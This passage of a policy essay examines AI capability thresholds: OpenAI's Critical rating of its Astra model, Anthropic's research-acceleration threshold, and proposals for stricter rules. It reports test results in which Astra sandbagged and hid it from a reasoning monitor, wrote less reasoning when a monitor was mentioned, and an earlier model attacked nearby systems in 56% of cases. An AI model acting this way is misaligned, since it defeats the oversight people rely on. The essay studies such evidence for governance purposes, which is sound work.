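In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when it issued its warning about Astra. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewrite was already under way.

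OpenAI does not appear to have issued a new version afterwards. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors its models from research to release, but does not replace the thresholds or the instruction to halt.

One advantage of the delay was that OpenAI judged Astra by a definition written 16 months earlier, which it could not have tailored to the model. OpenAI will write the next version while already selling a Critical model, so it will have an interest in rules that let it keep selling it.

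### What did outsiders check?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from several outside organisations that tested Astra before its release. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets with the strongest protection, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

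These results make OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical look cautious. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's own experts had tested the model on only one browser and one operating system, and it succeeded against both. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings as a reason to keep Astra at High. Its choice not to is the best evidence that it applied the threshold in good faith, although a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is.

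Outside testers provided less evidence on the safeguards. Four private companies tried to trick Astra into helping with prohibited tasks, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. It found abilities that could help the model do so, but it had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and drew no overall conclusion. SecureBio, a research group, tested only biological risks.

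None of these results is an independent judgment that Astra was safe to release. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership relied on an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI published only a summary because the full report could help attackers. It was reasonable to withhold the full report, but OpenAI could have let an outside auditor read it and publish a conclusion.

On 16 November, ten weeks after the release, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessments may provide better evidence about later models, but they came too late to inform the decision on Astra.

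### Did the threshold hold?

The warning led OpenAI to stop some valuable work, tighten security and limit what the public could do with the model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported the restrictions two days before the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with vetted defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests, the version for ordinary users completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate a working attack, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%.

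Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in some tests. When OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack nearby systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of cases and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

One objection is that a Critical rating came to mean OpenAI could release the model if its safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI, which wanted to release it, decided whether they were. Three weeks before it declared the safeguards sufficient, OpenAI was already saying that it would release Astra. NASA had a similar problem when the manager responsible for the Shuttle's boosters could waive his own launch constraint. OpenAI's decision involved far more testing and more people, but those people all worked for OpenAI.

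The monitoring that OpenAI relied on as a safeguard for its most dangerous model was also becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time on one set of questions, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy target and mentioned the monitor, but gave no instruction to evade it. Astra then wrote down less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught them all. If a model can hide its abilities, it could also be harder to tell whether it has crossed a threshold.

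OpenAI may have read "halt" loosely, but it did not otherwise set the threshold aside in any of the five ways seen with the euro's limits and other thresholds. Neither version of the framework permanently banned Critical models. The 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to release one once its leadership was satisfied with the safeguards, so most of the weakness was in the rule from the start.

It is also unclear how much the threshold delayed Astra. The 27 days between the warning and the release include testing that OpenAI would have done anyway, and OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. The threshold seems to have changed how OpenAI developed and released the model. It is unknown whether the threshold could have prevented a release, because OpenAI's leadership never had to reject a finished model whose safeguards it considered inadequate.

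## How could an AI capability threshold be written to hold?

The OpenAI leaders who wanted to release Astra also decided whether its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic revised its research threshold a week before the cut-off date for a report on it, and its policy did not require a pause once the company had met the threshold. Different wording could fix some of these problems, and seven design features would help. Each addresses one way an earlier threshold failed, but each also has a drawback.

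### Measurement by someone with no stake

An outside assessor would have less reason to choose a flattering description than the government or company being assessed. Greece compiled the budget figures that got it into the euro, and Anthropic wrote the public summary of its own acceleration. Drug trials use outside monitoring committees for the same reason.

A reviewer's independence depends partly on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the acceleration study in November, Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and Brinsa quotes METR as saying that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement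 "much more than would be ideal".

The assessment should also happen on a schedule. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on continued work with it.

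The main drawbacks of outside review are that it takes time and that developers have to show outsiders information competitors would like to have. METR published its review almost twelve weeks after the report it covered. Anthropic also points out that no well-established organisations do this work yet.

### A method and margin fixed in advance

Someone who can choose among several methods after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the answer they want. The remedy is to file the method with an outsider before the results exist, as researchers do for drug trials.

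The drawback is that tests of AI go out of date quickly, which is why Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024. The problem has since grown worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. A developer could file a new method for each model, rather than one for several years, and name in advance a replacement for any test that becomes too easy.

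A safety margin should allow for measurement error and for progress before the next measurement:

action level = dangerous level / (growth between measurements × measurement error)

Suppose progress becomes dangerous at twice the normal pace, acceleration could grow by 20% between reports, and the true figure could be 10% above the estimate. The action level is then 2 / (1.2 × 1.1), or about 1.5. But METR's estimate of 1.9 had a range extending to 2.8, which is 47% higher. Covering all of that error would lower the action level to 1.13, which an ordinary good year could trigger. With measurements this imprecise, a developer has to choose between frequent false alarms and a margin that doesn't cover the full error.

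An earlier indicator, such as researchers' productivity, can provide some of the margin instead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model their labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore give considerable warning of doubled progress. Productivity is hard to measure, though. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times in informal polls, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

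### Consequences that start by default, in small steps

A measurement above the threshold should start the consequence on a set date, without anyone having to recommend it or vote for it, unless somebody with the authority to stop it does so publicly. In 2003 the procedures against France and Germany stopped because ministers did not find a majority to continue. The EU's later reverse majority voting let a fine take effect unless ministers voted it down, but the Commission still had to recommend the fine, and it recommended zero. Rules for American banks largely work automatically when a bank's capital runs out. A missing measurement should also count as a crossing, or a developer could avoid the consequence by testing late.

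A false alarm would then do real harm, which is a good reason to begin with small steps. Large consequences also discourage people from admitting that a threshold has been crossed. According to GovAI, Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause partly by arguing that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a crossing, which would trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding consequences "may be sensible", but it has not added any for automated research.

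Small steps also have a weakness, because a company can accept a short delay as a routine part of doing business. Halac and Yared's finding that penalties should be all or nothing also appears to count against small steps, but it assumes that society can commit to the penalty, and nobody has yet done that with an AI developer.

### Revisions, exceptions and the old standard

A revision that loosens a threshold should apply only to models whose training starts afterwards. This rule would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. OpenAI accidentally showed that such a rule is workable in 2026, when it judged Astra by a definition it had written 16 months earlier. The current rules offer little protection, because Anthropic's board can approve changes after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish a new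 version on the day it takes effect. The drawback of a delay is that a known mistake stays in force for some months, though revisions that make a threshold stricter could apply at once.

Exceptions need to be public, temporary and burdensome for whoever uses them. NASA's manager could waive his launch constraint for six flights because each waiver required almost nothing of him, while a Swiss government that exceeds its spending ceiling has to make up for it later. For an AI developer, every day of an exception could be added to a later waiting period. Anthropic's policy has a mild version of this. If the company justifies going ahead largely by the risk that other developers already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report, not just two executives. But that approval does not expire. An expiry date might not hold either, since Switzerland extended its repayment period to 2035.

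The easiest safeguard to add is to keep reporting results against the old standard for a year or two after changing it. Eurostat did this for the 3% deficit limit throughout the reforms, so anyone could see which breaches the new rules excused. Old tests can become meaningless once models get full marks on them, but a developer can report that in one line.

### What do the laws and company policies contain?

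California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. The law does not set a capability threshold or require a halt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's share sale in November was worth at least $58 billion.

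If a law makes companies keep their promises, they have a reason to promise less. OpenAI left its instruction to halt out of the document it wrote for regulators, and GovAI notes that Anthropic also has a separate framework for meeting its legal obligations. This doesn't prove that either company was avoiding liability.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to allow a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable, but they judge that themselves. Outside evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up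 to 3% of worldwide revenue.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", with lower alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them. One level is for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and another is for AI that could automate the work of a research team. FutureSearch reports that DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. If a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind has to make a written case that releasing it is safe, and its own governance body decides whether the case is good enough.

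The table's entries are judgements.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | Some reports | If OpenAI thinks it necessary | At its discretion | Companies describe their approach | Yes, with exceptions |
| Method and margin fixed first | No | No | Alert thresholds only | No | Margin only |
| Consequence by default | In two narrow cases | A halt, which OpenAI can end | No release until it approves the safety case | No | No release if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
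| Graded steps | Few | Two levels | Alert, then critical level | Allowed | Required |
| Limits on exceptions | Higher approval | Publication | None set out | Material changes published | Changes reported to the EU |

None of the five prevents a revision from applying to a model already under assessment, or requires a company to keep reporting against its old standard. Rules that did so would be among the easiest to add.

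### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive set out what he wanted the law to require. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

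- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
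- Capability thresholds block models whose safety and security have not kept up.

The most unusual of these is the waiting period, which Amodei suggests setting at 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to lengthen it. The wait would start by default, without anyone having to show that a model was dangerous, so it would depend much less on judgement. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and that word could be interpreted as loosely as "satisfactory" in the euro treaty.

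Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's very uncertain estimates of what such delays achieve.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
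|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14 days for each of six more generations of models would gain only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until competitors do.

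David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it covers, for example because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. In *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), the Patriot Post also asked who would benefit most from the rules. Terry described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

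The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would help write rules it could easily afford to follow. If every company waits 75 days, a company that was two months ahead is still two months ahead. But several of the proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect companies from liability. Whether the law served Anthropic would depend on details Amodei leaves open, such as who licenses the testers and who may change the thresholds.

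*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had asked a better question in September, which was why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, as Anthropic showed in November. But a company that slows down alone can lose its place to one that doesn't, and only a government can require both to slow down. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made the opposite criticism of Amodei's September essay, which had compared METR's monitoring to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The November proposals partly answer this criticism by letting the government block a model.

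But a government may have a stake too. If it wants its country's companies to stay ahead of China's, it may be as reluctant to stop them as finance ministers were to fine France. The power to block a model would be safer with an agency that has to publish its reasons and that the president cannot easily overrule.

### Can anyone define the dangerous level?

The most common objection to strict thresholds is that nobody knows where to put them. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest that a company or government first decide how much risk (the likelihood and severity of harm) is acceptable, and use that to help choose a capability threshold. They recommend basing decisions mainly on the capability threshold, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

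To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack carried out with the help of AI, and 200 groups a year try to use a model for one. Each group's chance of success can then be at most 1 in 200,000. If safeguards stop 99% of the groups, those that get through can have a 1 in 2,000 chance, so the threshold is the level of capability at which a group with unrestricted access would succeed at that rate. If there are 2,000 such groups instead of 200, the threshold drops to 1 in 20,000. At a success rate of 1 in 2,000, a trial in which 100 groups attempted a harmless version of the task would usually record no successes, so its result could not be used to distinguish a safe model from one well over the threshold.

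This approach mainly helps people state their assumptions, and it will not produce a reliable number soon. But a threshold can be useful without marking the exact point of danger, and the euro's 3% limit probably was useful in this way. The uncertainty is also a reason for a larger safety margin, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers in Berkeley, recommends ample margins.

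Another option is to limit something easier to count than capabilities. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds, partly because he expects people to keep disputing whether a given model is safe enough. Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, but a cap on research is meant to slow progress, which requires less precision. Some of the data already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. Better methods could get more research out of the same computers, so the cap would have to fall over time, at a rate somebody would have to set.

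### Does a strict rule bind only the careful?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic gave much the same reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

Competition is a strong argument against a long halt, but most of the seven features don't slow a company down. A developer that files its method in advance, lets an outsider do the measuring, leaves the rules alone while it assesses a model and reports against its old standard gives up the freedom to describe its results favourably, but loses almost no time to its rivals. Competition is therefore a poor reason to omit these features, even if it justifies making a halt conditional on what others do.

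Making the halt itself hold would take a law that covers every developer in a country, and probably an agreement between countries. Lifland thinks America's lead over China is much too short for a domestic slowdown to be enough. Amodei mentions international coordination but relies on it much less.

### Who watches the measurer?

If a number triggers a consequence automatically, people who want to avoid it will put pressure on whoever produces the number. That happened to the American savings banks' regulator, which loosened its accounting rules as well as its capital requirement. After 2011 the EU moved much of the power to fine from ministers to the Commission, but the Commission was as lenient as the ministers had been.

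So an automatic rule still leaves some discretion, but it can narrow it, since an assessor who has to apply a method filed months earlier has fewer ways to be generous than a board deciding whether safeguards are "sufficient". Having three assessors work separately and using the middle figure also helps, because one who gives way cannot move the result outside the range of the other two. If the honest estimates are 1.9 and 2.1, for example, a third assessor who reports 1.0 only lowers the result to 1.9. But this triples the work in a field with few qualified people, and it fails if all three depend on the developer for income. Assessors would be less dependent if they were paid by a public body from a fee on all large developers.

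### The "doubling" threshold, redrafted

We can test these features on Anthropic's research threshold, using the events of August to November 2026. Suppose the policy had contained the following steps since the spring. Acceleration here means Anthropic's pace of progress divided by its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and that baseline stays fixed.

| Acceleration | Consequence |
|---|---|
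| 1.5 | Monthly measurement; a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones |
| 1.75 | The wait rises to 60 days |
| 2 | No new large training run until an outside assessor finds the protections against misuse and theft adequate |

Six rules go with the table:

- The figure that counts is the higher of Anthropic's own central estimate and that of an assessor chosen by the Trust. Both use a method filed in advance, and Anthropic publishes both figures.
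- The lower two steps apply whatever the cause, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work either way. The top step applies only if AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration.
- A level counts as crossed if Anthropic expects to cross it, as under the real policy.
- Each step starts 14 days after the figure is published or due. If there is no figure, the next step up applies.
- The board and the Trust can together suspend a step for up to 60 days, in public. Every day of suspension lengthens the next wait by a day.
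- A looser wording applies only to models whose training starts later, and reports give results under the old wording for two years.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the redraft would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic decided that a steady pace does not count | The August report gives results with and without this change |
| 14 August | The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2"; figures in the private one implied 1.97 | The public report says about 1.97; the 60-day wait starts on 28 August |
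| Late September | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5 | Nothing: the higher figure still counts |
| 5 November | METR estimated 1.9 from benchmarks and about 2 overall | The 60-day wait continues |
| 10 November | Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected | The halt on large training runs starts on 24 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a 14-day wait and a six-week delay to its next training run | Longer versions of both are already in force |

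The biggest change is that the public, and the investors who read Anthropic's documents in October, would have learned in August that the company was close to doubling its pace. The wait would have started three months earlier and lasted 60 days per model instead of 14. An outsider, rather than Anthropic, would also have decided when the delay to the next training run could end.

The wait would not have covered models Anthropic was already using, such as the one SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than anything the company had released. OpenAI would still have carried on with Astra. The measured figures, 1.97 and 1.9, would never have triggered the halt, so the top step would still have depended on Anthropic's willingness to declare what it expected. Zinner points out that the company has not disclosed which future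 models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Anyone who chooses the levels now already knows the results, which a preset threshold should avoid, so trying other levels is a useful check. With the private August figure, any level up to 1.95 would have triggered a step that month. With only the estimates that Mowshowitz collected from published documents, a level of 1.5 would have triggered a step in late September, a level of 1.75 in November, and a level of 2 not at all. Whether the company's private estimate counted therefore mattered more than the exact level.

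That is also the redraft's weakest point. METR gained access only on 12 August and finished in late October, so for almost twelve weeks nobody outside Anthropic could have contradicted the company's own number. If an estimate of 1.75 would have set the company back 60 days per model, its staff would have had a reason to arrive at 1.7. Anthropic was candid in August partly because its estimate had few consequences. An assessor who worked inside the company all year could shorten the gap. Anthropic has begun working with such assessors, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

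Anthropic's board could still repeal the whole policy under this wording. The rule on revisions would keep the old threshold for models already in training, which might last a few months. Keeping it longer would require a law that sets the threshold itself, because California's law requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company rewrite it.
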